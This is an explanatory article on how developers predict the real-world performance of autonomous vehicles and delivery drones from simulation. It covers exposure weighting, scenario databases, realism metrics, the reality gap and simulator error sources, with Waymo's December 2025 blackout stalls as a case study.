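# Predicting the Operational Performance of Autonomous Systems by Simulation

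## What is predicted, and why simulation is used

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a delegated task without continuous human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, planetary landers and combat aircraft with automated mission software, in which software makes many of the decisions that a driver or pilot used to make. Before such a system enters service, its developers have to judge how well it will perform, and a regulator or armed force often has to make its own assessment. Trials of the real machine rarely provide enough evidence, because they are slow and expensive and expose bystanders to the failures that testers are looking for. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that automated cars have a fatality rate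 comparable with that of human drivers. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where they can repeat a dangerous situation at will and run many copies of it at once. They then try to predict from the results what will happen in the real world.

### Why software is harder to predict than a mechanical part

Engineers have long known how to predict failures in parts that wear out. Nominally identical bearings fail at different times, so a manufacturer can run a sample until they fail, fit a distribution to their lifetimes and estimate the failure rate. Software does not wear out, but a design fault is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever circumstances trigger it. An engineer therefore learns little more from testing a hundred copies under identical conditions than from testing one. The failure rate of software depends largely on how often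 the triggering circumstances occur.

Learned components can also be hard to predict in untested conditions. Engineers can calculate how far a steel beam will bend under a new load, but there may be no comparable theory for a component that has learned from data, because its behaviour depends on the training examples as well as the code. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which the US Department of Defense (DoD) wrote mainly for its own test teams, gives the example of a vision component that triggers a stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Such a component could pass many tests with real stop signs and then stop the car in front of a red shopfront.

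Testers also cannot safely infer how an autonomous system will behave between the conditions they tested. Decision software has thresholds, so a small change in conditions can change what the system does. If the score for "pedestrian" falls just below the threshold, the car drives on when it would have braked a moment earlier. A beam, by contrast, bends slightly further under a slightly heavier load, so engineers can infer a good deal about the loads between two measurements. Testers would also have to cover billions to trillions of possible combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, other vehicles and their timing, by DoD's estimate.

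A change to the software can also require new evidence, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note, and developers change software often. Strictly, every release is a new *system under test*, the term for the software whose behaviour someone wants to predict, with or without its hardware. Old results apply to a new release only to the extent that someone can show the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. This may be the most practical argument for simulation, because a developer can rerun a library of simulated tests on each release, but nobody can drive the same millions of kilometres again.

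### System performance and operational performance

*System performance* is how well the system does a defined task under stated conditions. Examples are a car's stopping distance on wet asphalt and a drone's distance from the centre of its pad at touchdown. *Operational performance* is how well the system achieves its purpose in real service, with its real users, surroundings and mix of conditions. A system can do well on defined tasks and still do badly in service, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city.

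Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote human before proceeding, and with so many signals out at once, the requests arrived in a burst. Answers came late, cars waited in the road, and Waymo eventually paused the service. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a March 2026 hearing cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer. Some of the stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. Waymo had earlier referred to a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders. It had also declined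 to say how many vehicles stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The surge also delayed answers on the company's hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than a software failure in the cars.

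Queueing arithmetic shows how this can happen. If *c* assistants each need *s* minutes per request, they can clear *c*/*s* requests a minute. Delays stay short while requests arrive more slowly than that, but if they arrive faster, the backlog grows for as long as the outage lasts. Even a faithful test of one car at one dark junction would miss this, because it includes neither the number of assistants nor the number of other cars making requests. Experience in service had also been misleading, since Waymo says that the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

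It seems fair to count the remote assistants as part of the system, in which case the system did miss its specification. But whoever writes the specification still has to decide where the system ends, and a prediction covers only what lies inside that boundary.

The US military evaluates a system together with the people who use it. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines *operational effectiveness* as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions in real operating conditions. *Operational suitability* is the degree to which a force can put the system into field use and sustain it, taking account of reliability, maintenance, safety, manpower, logistics and training, among other things. In these terms, Waymo's late answers look like a suitability problem, too few people for the demand, that became an effectiveness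 problem within hours. The distinction is older than today's learned software. *Integrated Simulation Environment for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Perhinschi, Napolitano and Tamayo, 2010) already treated performance as one of four things to assess in establishing operational effectiveness, along with availability, efficiency and versatility.

### Replayed data and closed loops

The simplest way to test driving software on a computer is to replay recordings from a real vehicle's cameras and other sensors, and check what the software would have detected or decided. The inputs are real, which helps when testing whether the software recognises a cyclist. But once the software makes a different choice from the recorded vehicle, the recording no longer matches what the sensors would capture. If the software brakes earlier, for example, every later frame shows the road from a position the vehicle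 would not be in.

*Closed-loop simulation* removes that weakness by letting the system's actions change what it senses next. Suppose a delivery drone has to land on a pad. The simulator calculates what the drone's sensors would register from its current position, and the software under test turns those readings into motor commands. A flight model then calculates where the commands, gravity and wind move the drone over the next fraction of a second. The cycle repeats from the new position until touchdown. Small mistakes can build on one another. For example, a slightly wrong estimate of the pad's position tilts the drone, which changes the next image and may make the next estimate worse. Replay cannot show this build-up of errors, and that is one plausible reason why, in the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, tests on fixed inputs and closed-loop tests could disagree about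 which inputs cause failures.

In a closed-loop simulation, the simulator has to generate the inputs. The difference between a simulated execution and the corresponding real one is called the *reality gap*, and developers try to narrow it by putting real components into the loop. Engineers name each resulting set-up after the most complete real component in it.

| Set-up | What is real | What the computer supplies |
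|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; even the driving logic is a model | Everything |
| Software-in-the-loop | The system's actual software | Vehicle, sensors and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the control computer | Sensor inputs and surroundings |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings |
| Mixed reality | A physical vehicle in a physical place | Added actors or stimuli, such as a virtual pedestrian |

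Moving up this ladder brings in kinds of failure that the lower rungs leave out. Software-in-the-loop runs can reveal coding mistakes that a model of the logic would not contain. Adding the real control computer may show that a decision arrives too late because that computer is slower than the developer's workstation. Testing a whole vehicle adds the effects of its brakes, tyres and play in the steering. The higher rungs are also slower, since physical equipment runs in real time. DoD warns that even in software-only simulation, some decision software works properly only in real time, so running it faster can reduce realism.

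Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the names of test set-ups do not specify which components are real. They propose describing each set-up by six components: the scenario (the road and environmental conditions), the other actors, perception, localisation, actuation, and the control computer with its software. Two developers can both report vehicle-in-the-loop tests even if one vehicle's camera recorded a real street and the other vehicle received rendered images. If the fog is simulated, using real brakes adds little support to a claim that a vehicle can detect pedestrians in fog.

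Comparing several kinds of test on one machine is the natural way to find out what each adds. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared actuation, perception and behaviour in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully physical tests of a single small vehicle, using two designs of driving software. The vehicle was a scale model driving indoors, so the physical tests do not by themselves show that the results transfer to full-size cars.

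### Checking the simulator

In its instruction on modelling and simulation, DoD (2024) defines three terms used in defence work for checking simulators. *Verification* is checking whether the simulator correctly implements what its developers intended. *Validation* is measuring how accurately it represents the real world for a stated use. *Accreditation* is an authority's official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose.

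Suppose the drone's simulator contains a model of gusts. Verification establishes that the code computes the gusts that the equations prescribe. Validation compares those gusts, and the landings flown in them, with measurements at real pads. A simulator can pass verification perfectly and fail validation, because the equations describe open fields and the pads stand between houses. Accreditation comes last and is a decision more than a measurement, since someone has to accept the remaining error for the purpose at hand. (Engineers also use "verification" and "validation" for checks on the autonomous system itself. Here the two words refer to the simulator.)

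The purpose has to be specific. DoD requires a statement of intended use that names the class of problem, how analysts will apply the simulator and the kind of output they want. It mentions fielding decisions and trade-off studies as separate classes. The separation matters because how good a simulator needs to be differs a great deal from one use to another.

### Finding faults, comparing designs, predicting a rate

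Developers use simulation to find faults, to choose between designs and to predict how often something will go wrong in service. People often treat success at one of these as evidence for another. A little notation shows why they should not. Divide the drone's deliveries into *n* kinds of condition. Let *e*₁ be the exposure to the first kind, meaning how often it occurs in service, here as a share of all deliveries, and let *f*₁ be the probability that a landing in it fails. The overall failure rate is then

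*R* = *e*₁*f*₁ + *e*₂*f*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*f*ₙ

Finding faults requires very little of this sum. A single simulated landing that fails for a reason that also exists in the real drone is useful, whatever its exposure. If the simulator is harsher than reality, it will produce false alarms, which waste engineers' time, but engineers can discard them after tracing the cause or flying the case for real. A simulator that is too benign will miss faults, but the ones it finds are still useful.

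To compare two designs, a simulator only has to rank them correctly. If it reproduces only half of the real failures of each design, both estimated failure rates will be half their true values, and the better design will still have the lower rate. The ranking can be wrong when the error favours one design. For example, if one drone lands by camera and another by satellite navigation, a simulator that renders every image without glare or dirt on the lens will make the camera design look better than it is, perhaps by enough to reverse the order.

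Predicting a failure rate in service is the most demanding use of a simulator, because every important term has to be right in absolute size. A simulator that misses half of the failures can still rank designs correctly, but the rate it predicts will be half the true one, and more runs will not reveal the error. Errors can also offset each other. A simulator may produce too many failures in fog and too few in gusts, so that the total agrees with experience until the drone moves to a windier town. When real failures are rare, a simulator error too small to affect a choice between designs can be larger than the true failure rate.

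The most common confusion is to treat results from the first use, finding faults, as if they served the last, predicting performance in service. A team looking for faults deliberately simulates hard landings, so the share that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in service. Even if every simulated landing succeeds, the team can't estimate that rate without knowing how those landings relate to the ones customers will order.

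### The prediction as a chain

To predict a rate, analysts describe the operating conditions, simulate the system in them, record the outcomes, correct these against reality and estimate the uncertainty. For the drone, they first describe the conditions in which it will fly and estimate its exposure to each. Even a good simulator cannot make up for a condition omitted at this stage. For example, a list that included only single dark junctions would have missed the city-wide blackout that caused problems for Waymo. Analysts then need a simulator that represents the drone, its sensors and its surroundings well enough to support the claim they want to make.

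Analysts run the simulator over the conditions, record whether the drone lands or fails to land, and weight these outcomes by exposure. The result describes only the simulated drone, so to correct it they fly some of the same landings for real. These *paired trials*, in which one scenario runs both physically and in simulation, measure the reality gap and show whether the simulated figure is too high or too low. Finally, analysts assess the uncertainty, which has three sources. The first is the limited number of runs and flights, and adding more reduces it. The second is doubt about the exposures. The third is doubt about whether a correction learned from the real flights also holds for landings that nobody flew, and more simulated runs do not reduce it.

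## Describing the conditions the system will meet

A predicted failure rate is an average of the failure rates in different conditions, weighted by exposure. Written as probabilities, the earlier sum is

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure given condition)

The formula is correct only if the conditions do not overlap and together cover everything that happens in service. Simulation supplies the second factor, but the first depends on weather, streets and customers, so an error in it makes the prediction wrong even if the simulator is perfect.

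The delivery drone, an invented example with invented numbers, shows how large the effect can be. Its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which its developer intends it to operate, consists of calm air, gusts and severe gusts. A flight counts as a failure if the drone does not land on its pad.

| Wind at the pad | Share of flights | Simulated failure rate | Failures in 100,000 flights |
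|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 0.0001 | 9 |
| Gusts | 9.5% | 0.002 | 19 |
| Severe gusts | 0.5% | 0.09 | 45 |
| All flights | 100% | 0.00073 | 73 |

The developer estimates that severe gusts occur on 0.5% of flights and cause 45 of the 73 failures predicted per 100,000 flights. If severe gusts actually occur on 1% of flights, and calm air on 89.5%, the drone will fail about 118 times per 100,000 flights. That is roughly 60% more often than predicted, even though every simulated landing was accurate.

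A developer could easily make an error of that size. If the estimate came from weather records for 1,000 flights, five of them in severe gusts, a 95% confidence interval for the true share of flights in severe gusts would run from about 0.16% to 1.2%, even if the weather on each flight were independent of the rest. If the share of flights in calm air changed to make up the difference, the predicted number of failures would range from about 43 to 133. Extra simulator runs would not narrow that range, even if the developer simulated severe gusts more often than they occur.

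Some failures also do more harm than others. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) therefore includes a third factor, the consequences of a crash. It estimates risk by multiplying exposure, crash probability and severity of injury for each scenario, then adding the results across the whole ODD.

### Where the weights come from

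In the early 1990s John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described how to build an *operational profile* for software, a list of what people will do with a program and how often they will do each thing. The analyst starts with the types of customer, then works down to the users within each type, the modes in which they run the system, the functions they need in each mode and the operations that make up each function. Multiplying the shares at each level gives the probability of an operation. For example, if pharmacies place 30% of the drone company's orders and 20% of those go out after dark, night flights for pharmacies make up 6% of all flights.

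Developers build an operational profile from records of use, and the number of records varies widely. A telephone exchange logs every call, so the maker of a new exchange may have millions of records from the old one. A company launching its first drone may have only a sales forecast and a small pilot scheme. Because an operational profile covers only the demands users make on a system, the developer of a machine that works outdoors also has to add data about its surroundings, such as gusts of wind and flocks of birds.

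Aviation researchers can get data on these conditions from radar. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built statistical *encounter models* to test collision-avoidance systems, which warn pilots when another aircraft comes too close. Its researchers used months of recordings from more than 130 radars across the United States. From each track they calculated the aircraft's altitude, speed, rate of climb and rate of turn. They then estimated how these quantities depend on one another and change from second to second, and stored the result as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables. To generate a test, a computer uses the tables to draw a starting state for two aircraft and then their manoeuvres, step by step. After simulating many encounters, analysts multiply the share that end in a near-collision by the number of encounters per flight hour to estimate the rate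 of near-collisions.

The method combines ordinary manoeuvres in new ways, so it can produce encounters that no radar ever recorded. This is its main advantage, since real near-collisions are too few to support an estimate. But it relies on pilots flying much the same way just before a near-collision as they do at other times. The laboratory built a separate model for encounters in which an air traffic controller may be intervening, because the two flight paths then depend on each other. Radar coverage is also poor at the low altitudes where delivery drones fly.

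For driverless cars, the test conditions usually come from a *scenario database*. A scenario describes the surroundings, other actors and events over time in a form that a team can run as one test. Op den Camp and de Gelder, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, list Safety Pool, ADScene and scenario.center alongside TNO's own database, StreetWise. To build such a database from everyday driving, analysts use software that searches recordings for events of a given type, such as another car cutting in, and notes parameters such as the gap and the difference in speed. They count the events to estimate exposure, fit distributions to the parameters and draw test scenarios from those distributions.

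Databases also contain scenarios from accident records and experts' knowledge. These show what can happen, which is useful for finding faults, but not how often it happens. To estimate exposure, Op den Camp and de Gelder rely on a continuous flow of data from vehicles that drive many kilometres.

Sorting traffic data into many categories can leave few examples in each. For *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) extracted 14,058 scenarios from highD, a public set of drone recordings of German highways. Each scenario contains up to nine vehicles and lasts three seconds, for a total of about 12 hours if none overlap. A neural network then sorted the scenarios into as many as 253 categories. The researchers had selected roughly equal numbers of lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right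 and vehicles staying in lane. This balance helps a network learn to tell the three apart, but the shares of scenarios in the data set do not show how often they occur on a real highway.

### Simulating other people

Unlike wind, drivers and pedestrians respond to what a vehicle does. The easiest way to simulate them is to replay their recorded movements. But replayed road users, like replayed sensor data, do not respond when the tested car departs from the recording, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which describes a public benchmark for simulated road users. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did, the replayed car behind carries on at its recorded speed and hits it, though a real driver would probably have avoided the collision. Replay can also hide failures. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the original car merge, the replayed driver will also slow down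 for software that merges so late or so abruptly that a real driver might not have given way.

The traditional alternative is a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula used in many simulators that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Cars that follow it react, but rigidly. The choice between replayed and rule-following cars strongly affects scores in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, a learned program for choosing a car's path, scored 90 out of 100 among replayed cars and 83 among rule-following ones. The score for the paths that human drivers had taken fell from 93.5 to 80.3. The human driving was identical in both tests, but the rule-following cars no longer did what the humans had been responding to.

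Newer simulators use driver models trained on recordings of people driving. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng and colleagues (2025) replaced rule-following traffic with learned traffic that reacts. Learned path-choosing programs then did better relative to the others, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). That paper also summarises work by Hagedorn and colleagues (2025), who made a similar change, tested many programs, and found that rule-following traffic had made them look better than they were. The programs' scores fell by different amounts, which changed their ranking. Ranking two designs is supposed to be easier than predicting a failure rate, but even the ranking depended on how the other drivers were simulated.

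According to the same 2026 paper, the scoring rules may explain part of the change in scores, so it should not all be attributed to the traffic. Some of the rules reward a path for staying close to the one the human took, which penalises software that drives well but differently. As the traffic becomes more reactive, the human's path becomes harder to follow, so the penalty grows.

### Scoring realism

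The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public benchmark for learned models of traffic. Each entrant's model receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, and must produce 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. There is only one real outcome to compare them with, because nobody can rerun a real street from the same starting point. The benchmark therefore measures how probable the real outcome was according to the 32 simulated ones.

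It does this for ten features: four describe motion (such as speed), three describe interaction (such as time to collision) and three describe how road users behave relative to the map (such as leaving the road). Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, set out the calculation. The range of each feature is divided into 20 bands. If 8 of the 32 futures put a car in the same speed band as the real car at some moment, the model gave that speed a probability of 0.25. The score *g* for a feature is the geometric mean of these probabilities over road users and moments, and the overall score is a weighted sum of the ten:

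realism = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*g*₁₀

Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because real drivers in the same position do different things. An accurate set of simulated futures therefore has to spread its probability over several bands.

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a score of 0.3985 for traffic that keeps its current speed and direction, and 0.7855 for SMART-R1, the strongest learned model in its comparison. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their own model. SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

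The differences between the top-scoring models mean very little. Ahmadi and colleagues' model leads TrajTok, a 2025 entry, by 0.0006 in their own table, but TrajTok's score differs by 0.0009 between that table (0.7861) and Lu and colleagues' (0.7852). Ahmadi and colleagues also trained their model to increase the realism score directly. They acknowledge that the score is only a proxy, and that progress may have levelled off because the measure is flawed rather than because simulators are nearly perfect.

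A model can score well even when it gets collisions wrong, which is a more serious problem for predicting failures. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725 but collided less often. Most driving is uneventful, so a model can score well by reproducing ordinary speeds and distances while getting the last second before a crash wrong. Errors also build up over time. By the end of eight seconds, road users in Lu and colleagues' simulations left the drivable area 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as in the recordings, and many tests need to run longer.

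Part of the difficulty is that most recorded data sets reduce a street to moving boxes and lines on a map. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) give the example of a driver who slows down near a blind junction. A model trained on boxes learns that the car slowed, but its data do not include the wall that blocked the driver's view. The researchers added data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and report a 36% reduction in collision rates, with larger gains in scenes that were only partly visible.

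### Testing whether the list is complete

Even with good weights and realistic road users, a developer's list of conditions may be incomplete, and engineers have few methods for showing that it is complete. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a car manufacturer to propose and rate problems in testing automated driving. One of the two top-rated problems, at 4.4 out of 5, was how to argue that testing is complete for "end-to-end" software, in which learned components largely replace the separate modules for perception and planning. The researchers searched for work on that question and judged one of the 159 papers they found relevant. They excluded work on other kinds of software, however, so other papers on completeness may exist.

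The rarer a kind of scenario is, the more data a developer needs to support a claim of completeness. If a kind of scenario makes up a share *p* of driving, the chance of missing it in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A developer would therefore need about 300,000 scenarios to be 95% sure of seeing a kind that occurs once in 100,000. Roßberg and colleagues treated the question as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to collect every coupon. They required every known category and one new one to appear. For a new category that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, they also arrived at about 300,000, compared with the 9,841 scenarios in their training set.

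Their results also depended on how finely they divided the traffic. With a new category that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, they needed 3,853 scenarios for 64 categories and 35,773 for 253. Finer division creates rarer categories, and the data set must include each one. A developer can therefore make a data set look complete by merging categories, but this groups scenarios that differ in important ways. If the drone's developer merged gusts with severe gusts, the combined failure rate would be 0.0064. That figure would be correct only while one gusty flight in 20 was severe, so it would be wrong in a windier town.

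Automatic sorting can also hide new kinds of scenario. The network that Roßberg and colleagues used assigns each scenario to the nearest existing category, so it will put even a very strange event in a familiar category unless someone checks how badly it fits. They point out that methods that rely on expert labels also miss unknown kinds of scenario, because nobody has written a label for them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

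The Good-Turing method can estimate what share of service will involve conditions missing from the list, without identifying those conditions. Statisticians also use it to estimate how many words or species a sample has missed. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the estimate as the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. This works because a flight picked at random from the records would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if it was the only one of its kind. The chance of that is the number of such flights divided by the total.

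Suppose the drone's developer has records of 10,000 flights, in which 12 kinds of flight appear exactly once. An estimated 0.12% of future flights, or 120 in every 100,000, would then be of kinds not in the records. If those flights failed as often as landings in severe gusts, they would add about 11 failures to the predicted 73. If they all failed, they would add 120. The method estimates how often unseen kinds of flight will occur but not how often they will fail, so a cautious developer would have to report 120 as a bound on the added failures.

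Seeing a kind of scenario once is rarely enough to estimate how the system performs in it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate the share of service made up of scenarios with fewer recorded examples than a chosen minimum. Both estimates assume that the records come from the same mix of conditions as later service, so twelve months of flights in one town are weak evidence of the unseen share in another.

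A scenario set can also contain every condition but in the wrong combinations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) shows that *n* independent yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ classes of scenario. With three features there are eight classes, so a database with examples of only one covers 12.5% of them. The paper's method uses a tree of features to remove impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a single-lane road. The coverage percentage counts every class equally, although the one class covered might account for nearly all traffic or almost none.

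To weight combinations correctly, analysts need to know which conditions occur together. Suppose heavy rain affects 2% of the drone's flights. If rain and severe gusts were independent, they would coincide on 10 flights in 100,000. But storms bring both. If 40% of flights in severe gusts also had heavy rain, they would coincide on 200. A developer who estimated each exposure accurately and multiplied them would underestimate how often they coincide by a factor of 20, and the combination of a wet lens and a tilting drone might make failure especially likely on those flights. The linked tables in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's encounter models are designed to preserve such dependence, but they need enough data to estimate it.

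Developers also have to decide how many tests to run within each category. Software that passes a hard case may still fail easier ones of the same type, although many test methods assume it won't. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in most of the eight openly available driving programs it tested. It also found that a program that completed a manoeuvre would not necessarily complete it again when started partway through. One success in a category is therefore weak evidence about the rest of it, even if the list of categories is complete.

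### When the conditions change

All these methods estimate future conditions from past ones. After launch, the drone company may expand to a hillside suburb or start delivering in winter, and either change would alter the weights. The new weights may matter even if no new condition appears, since moving half a percentage point of flights from calm air to severe gusts raised the expected failures from 73 to 118.

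People also adapt to the system. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may step out in front of them more readily, and drivers may cut in more closely. After a few missed landings, the drone's customers might move their landing pads next to a wall for shelter, where the air swirls. The conditions the system meets therefore depend partly on its own behavior, so a new software release can change those conditions as well as how the system responds to them. Recordings made before launch cannot contain these reactions, and simulated road users trained on those recordings will not show them either.

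One response is to keep collecting more varied data. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that let a developer search several scenario databases through one interface and are developing measures of how well the results cover an ODD. Pooling data makes it more likely that a rare scenario appears somewhere, but does not by itself give the right exposure, because a mixture of data from several countries may not match the traffic in any of them. Op den Camp and de Gelder also describe monitoring after launch, which can reveal when the system or its surroundings depart from what the developer expected. This comes too late for the original prediction, but the developer can use it to correct the weights before the next one.

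A system can also monitor for conditions outside its ODD while operating. The drone's developer could remove severe gusts from the ODD, and have the drone measure the wind near the pad and turn back when it is too strong. If the drone detected nine in ten severe gusts, 450 of the 500 affected flights in every 100,000 would turn back. The remaining 50 would produce four or five failures, so the total would fall from 73 to about 33 if turning back were safe. But 450 customers would not get their parcels, so operational performance might be worse by the company's own standards. The prediction would also depend on the share of severe gusts that the drone detects. And a wind sensor would not detect other hazards, such as a washing line across the pad.

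## The parts of a simulator and the errors each brings

The probability of failure in each condition, such as the 0.09 for the invented drone's landings in severe gusts, comes from a simulator. The simulator calculates each landing in small steps, often 20 or more per simulated second. At each step several models run one after another, and an error in one model's output passes into the next one's input.

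### One step of a simulated landing

The step starts with the scene, which includes the wind and the positions of the pad, walls, trees and people. Developers usually model shapes and surfaces well but leave out finer variation. For instance, a gust model may apply one wind speed to the whole drone, although air curling round a chimney can lift one rotor while pushing another down. The simulated drone then mostly drifts sideways, while the real one may also tip, swinging its camera away from the pad.

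A sensor model then turns the scene into signals. The simplest radar model follows a beam to an object and straight back. Real radar signals also bounce off crash barriers, lorries and the road, an effect called multipath, and the extra echoes can look like a vehicle that isn't there. A car that brakes for these echoes won't do so in a simulator without multipath, so its developer will underestimate how often another car hits it from behind. Multipath also affects satellite navigation between houses, where reflected signals can shift the drone's estimated position by metres.

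Some simulators save computing time by not simulating the sensors. They give the decision software a list of nearby objects, taken directly from the simulated scene, and add random errors to imitate perception. These errors can have the right average rate but the wrong pattern over time. Suppose the drone's vision software fails to find the pad in 10% of frames. If the failures are independent, the chance that any five consecutive frames all fail is 1 in 100,000. If low sun causes the failures, they come in long runs, and that chance may be close to 10%. Modelling perception accurately matters because, in Lambertenghi's experiments with a small car, differences in what the car perceived changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved.

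In software-in-the-loop tests the decision software is real, so the errors it brings come from its timing and its build. Its commands go to models of the motors and airframe. A simple model makes thrust proportional to the command without limit. A real rotor has a maximum thrust, which falls as the battery drains. A drone that needs most of that thrust to stay up has little left to resist a sideways push. The simulated drone therefore recovers from gusts that would carry the real one off the pad. The error is largest in severe gusts, which cause most of the predicted failures.

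Tyres have a similar limit. A car braking from 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs about 14 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.8, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, but 29 metres if it is 0.4, as it might be on a wet road. A simulator that leaves out the water can therefore predict half the true stopping distance, even if it reproduces every decision the car makes.

Finally, the simulator moves everything to its new position and checks for contact. At 20 steps a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves a metre between checks, so the simulator can miss a collision with a thin post unless it also checks the path in between. Landing is also hard to simulate, because a real drone can bounce or slide on a wet pad, and those last few centimetres may decide whether the landing counts as a failure.

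Simulators that handle these stages differently can give different test results. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping software drove the same road in three simulators, failing the test in Donkey and BeamNG but passing in Udacity. The car reached the end of the road in all three but took a different path in each. At least one result would be wrong for a real car, but a developer couldn't tell which from these results alone, or which stage caused the difference.

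### Calculations that take no time

Software on a real vehicle has to compute commands while everything around it keeps moving. Many simulators instead run in lockstep, stopping the simulated clock while the software computes and restarting it when the command is ready. A calculation that takes 200 milliseconds on a drone's computer then takes no simulated time. If a gust is pushing the drone sideways at 2 metres per second, the real drone moves 40 centimetres before it responds, while the simulated one responds immediately. Crowded scenes often take longer to process, so lockstep may omit the longest delays in the hardest cases.

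If the clock runs freely, the delay depends on the test computer. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), which tested Baidu's Apollo driving software, reports that simulations became slower and less responsive as the simulator ran many test cases. An overloaded server could therefore cause what looks like a fault in the car. It is better to measure delays on the vehicle's own computer, under a realistic load, and insert them into simulated time. Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks, simulates its onboard computer's delays, according to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*.

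Measuring the software can also slow it down. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the inputs to Apollo's planning module, which chooses the car's path. Recording added about 50 milliseconds to a calculation that typically took 220, an increase of 22.75%. At 15 metres per second, a car travels about 75 centimetres in the extra 50 milliseconds.

### Different builds and imitation hardware

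The software in the simulator may differ from the software that flies. Developers often compile a version for simulation with extra logging and a camera driver that reads rendered images. Someone may also switch off a safety monitor because it keeps interrupting tests, or load an outdated map. Engineers may compress a neural network to fit the drone's small processor, and compression can move a detection score from just above a threshold to just below it. If the simulator ran the uncompressed network, its results may not apply to the drone.

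Packaging the software with everything it depends on removes some of these differences. *Autonomous and Composable M&S System of Systems* (Mittal, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a test environment for US defence work built from containers, which package a program with its own libraries and keep it separate from other programs. AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator from NVIDIA, also uses containers. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), AlpaSim's renderer, physics and driving software run as separate services, which can be in different data centres. Requests from many simulated drives may arrive out of order, so each service must track which drive it is working on. A tracking mistake could send one car the images meant for another.

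A container does not include the drone's processor. Developers who lack enough real flight computers can use an emulator, a program that imitates one processor on another. An emulator may reproduce the result of each instruction but not the time it takes, or the slowdown when two tasks compete for memory or the chip overheats. Tests on such an emulator can therefore reveal that the software will crash on the flight computer but miss that it will respond too late.

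### Runs that do not repeat

A simulator should include some randomness, because real gusts and drivers vary. Developers control it with a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws and is meant to make runs exactly repeatable. Runs with the same seed often still differ. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists rendering, physics calculations and concurrency among the causes. With concurrency, tasks that run in parallel can finish in a different order each time. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between identical runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator built on a video game engine.

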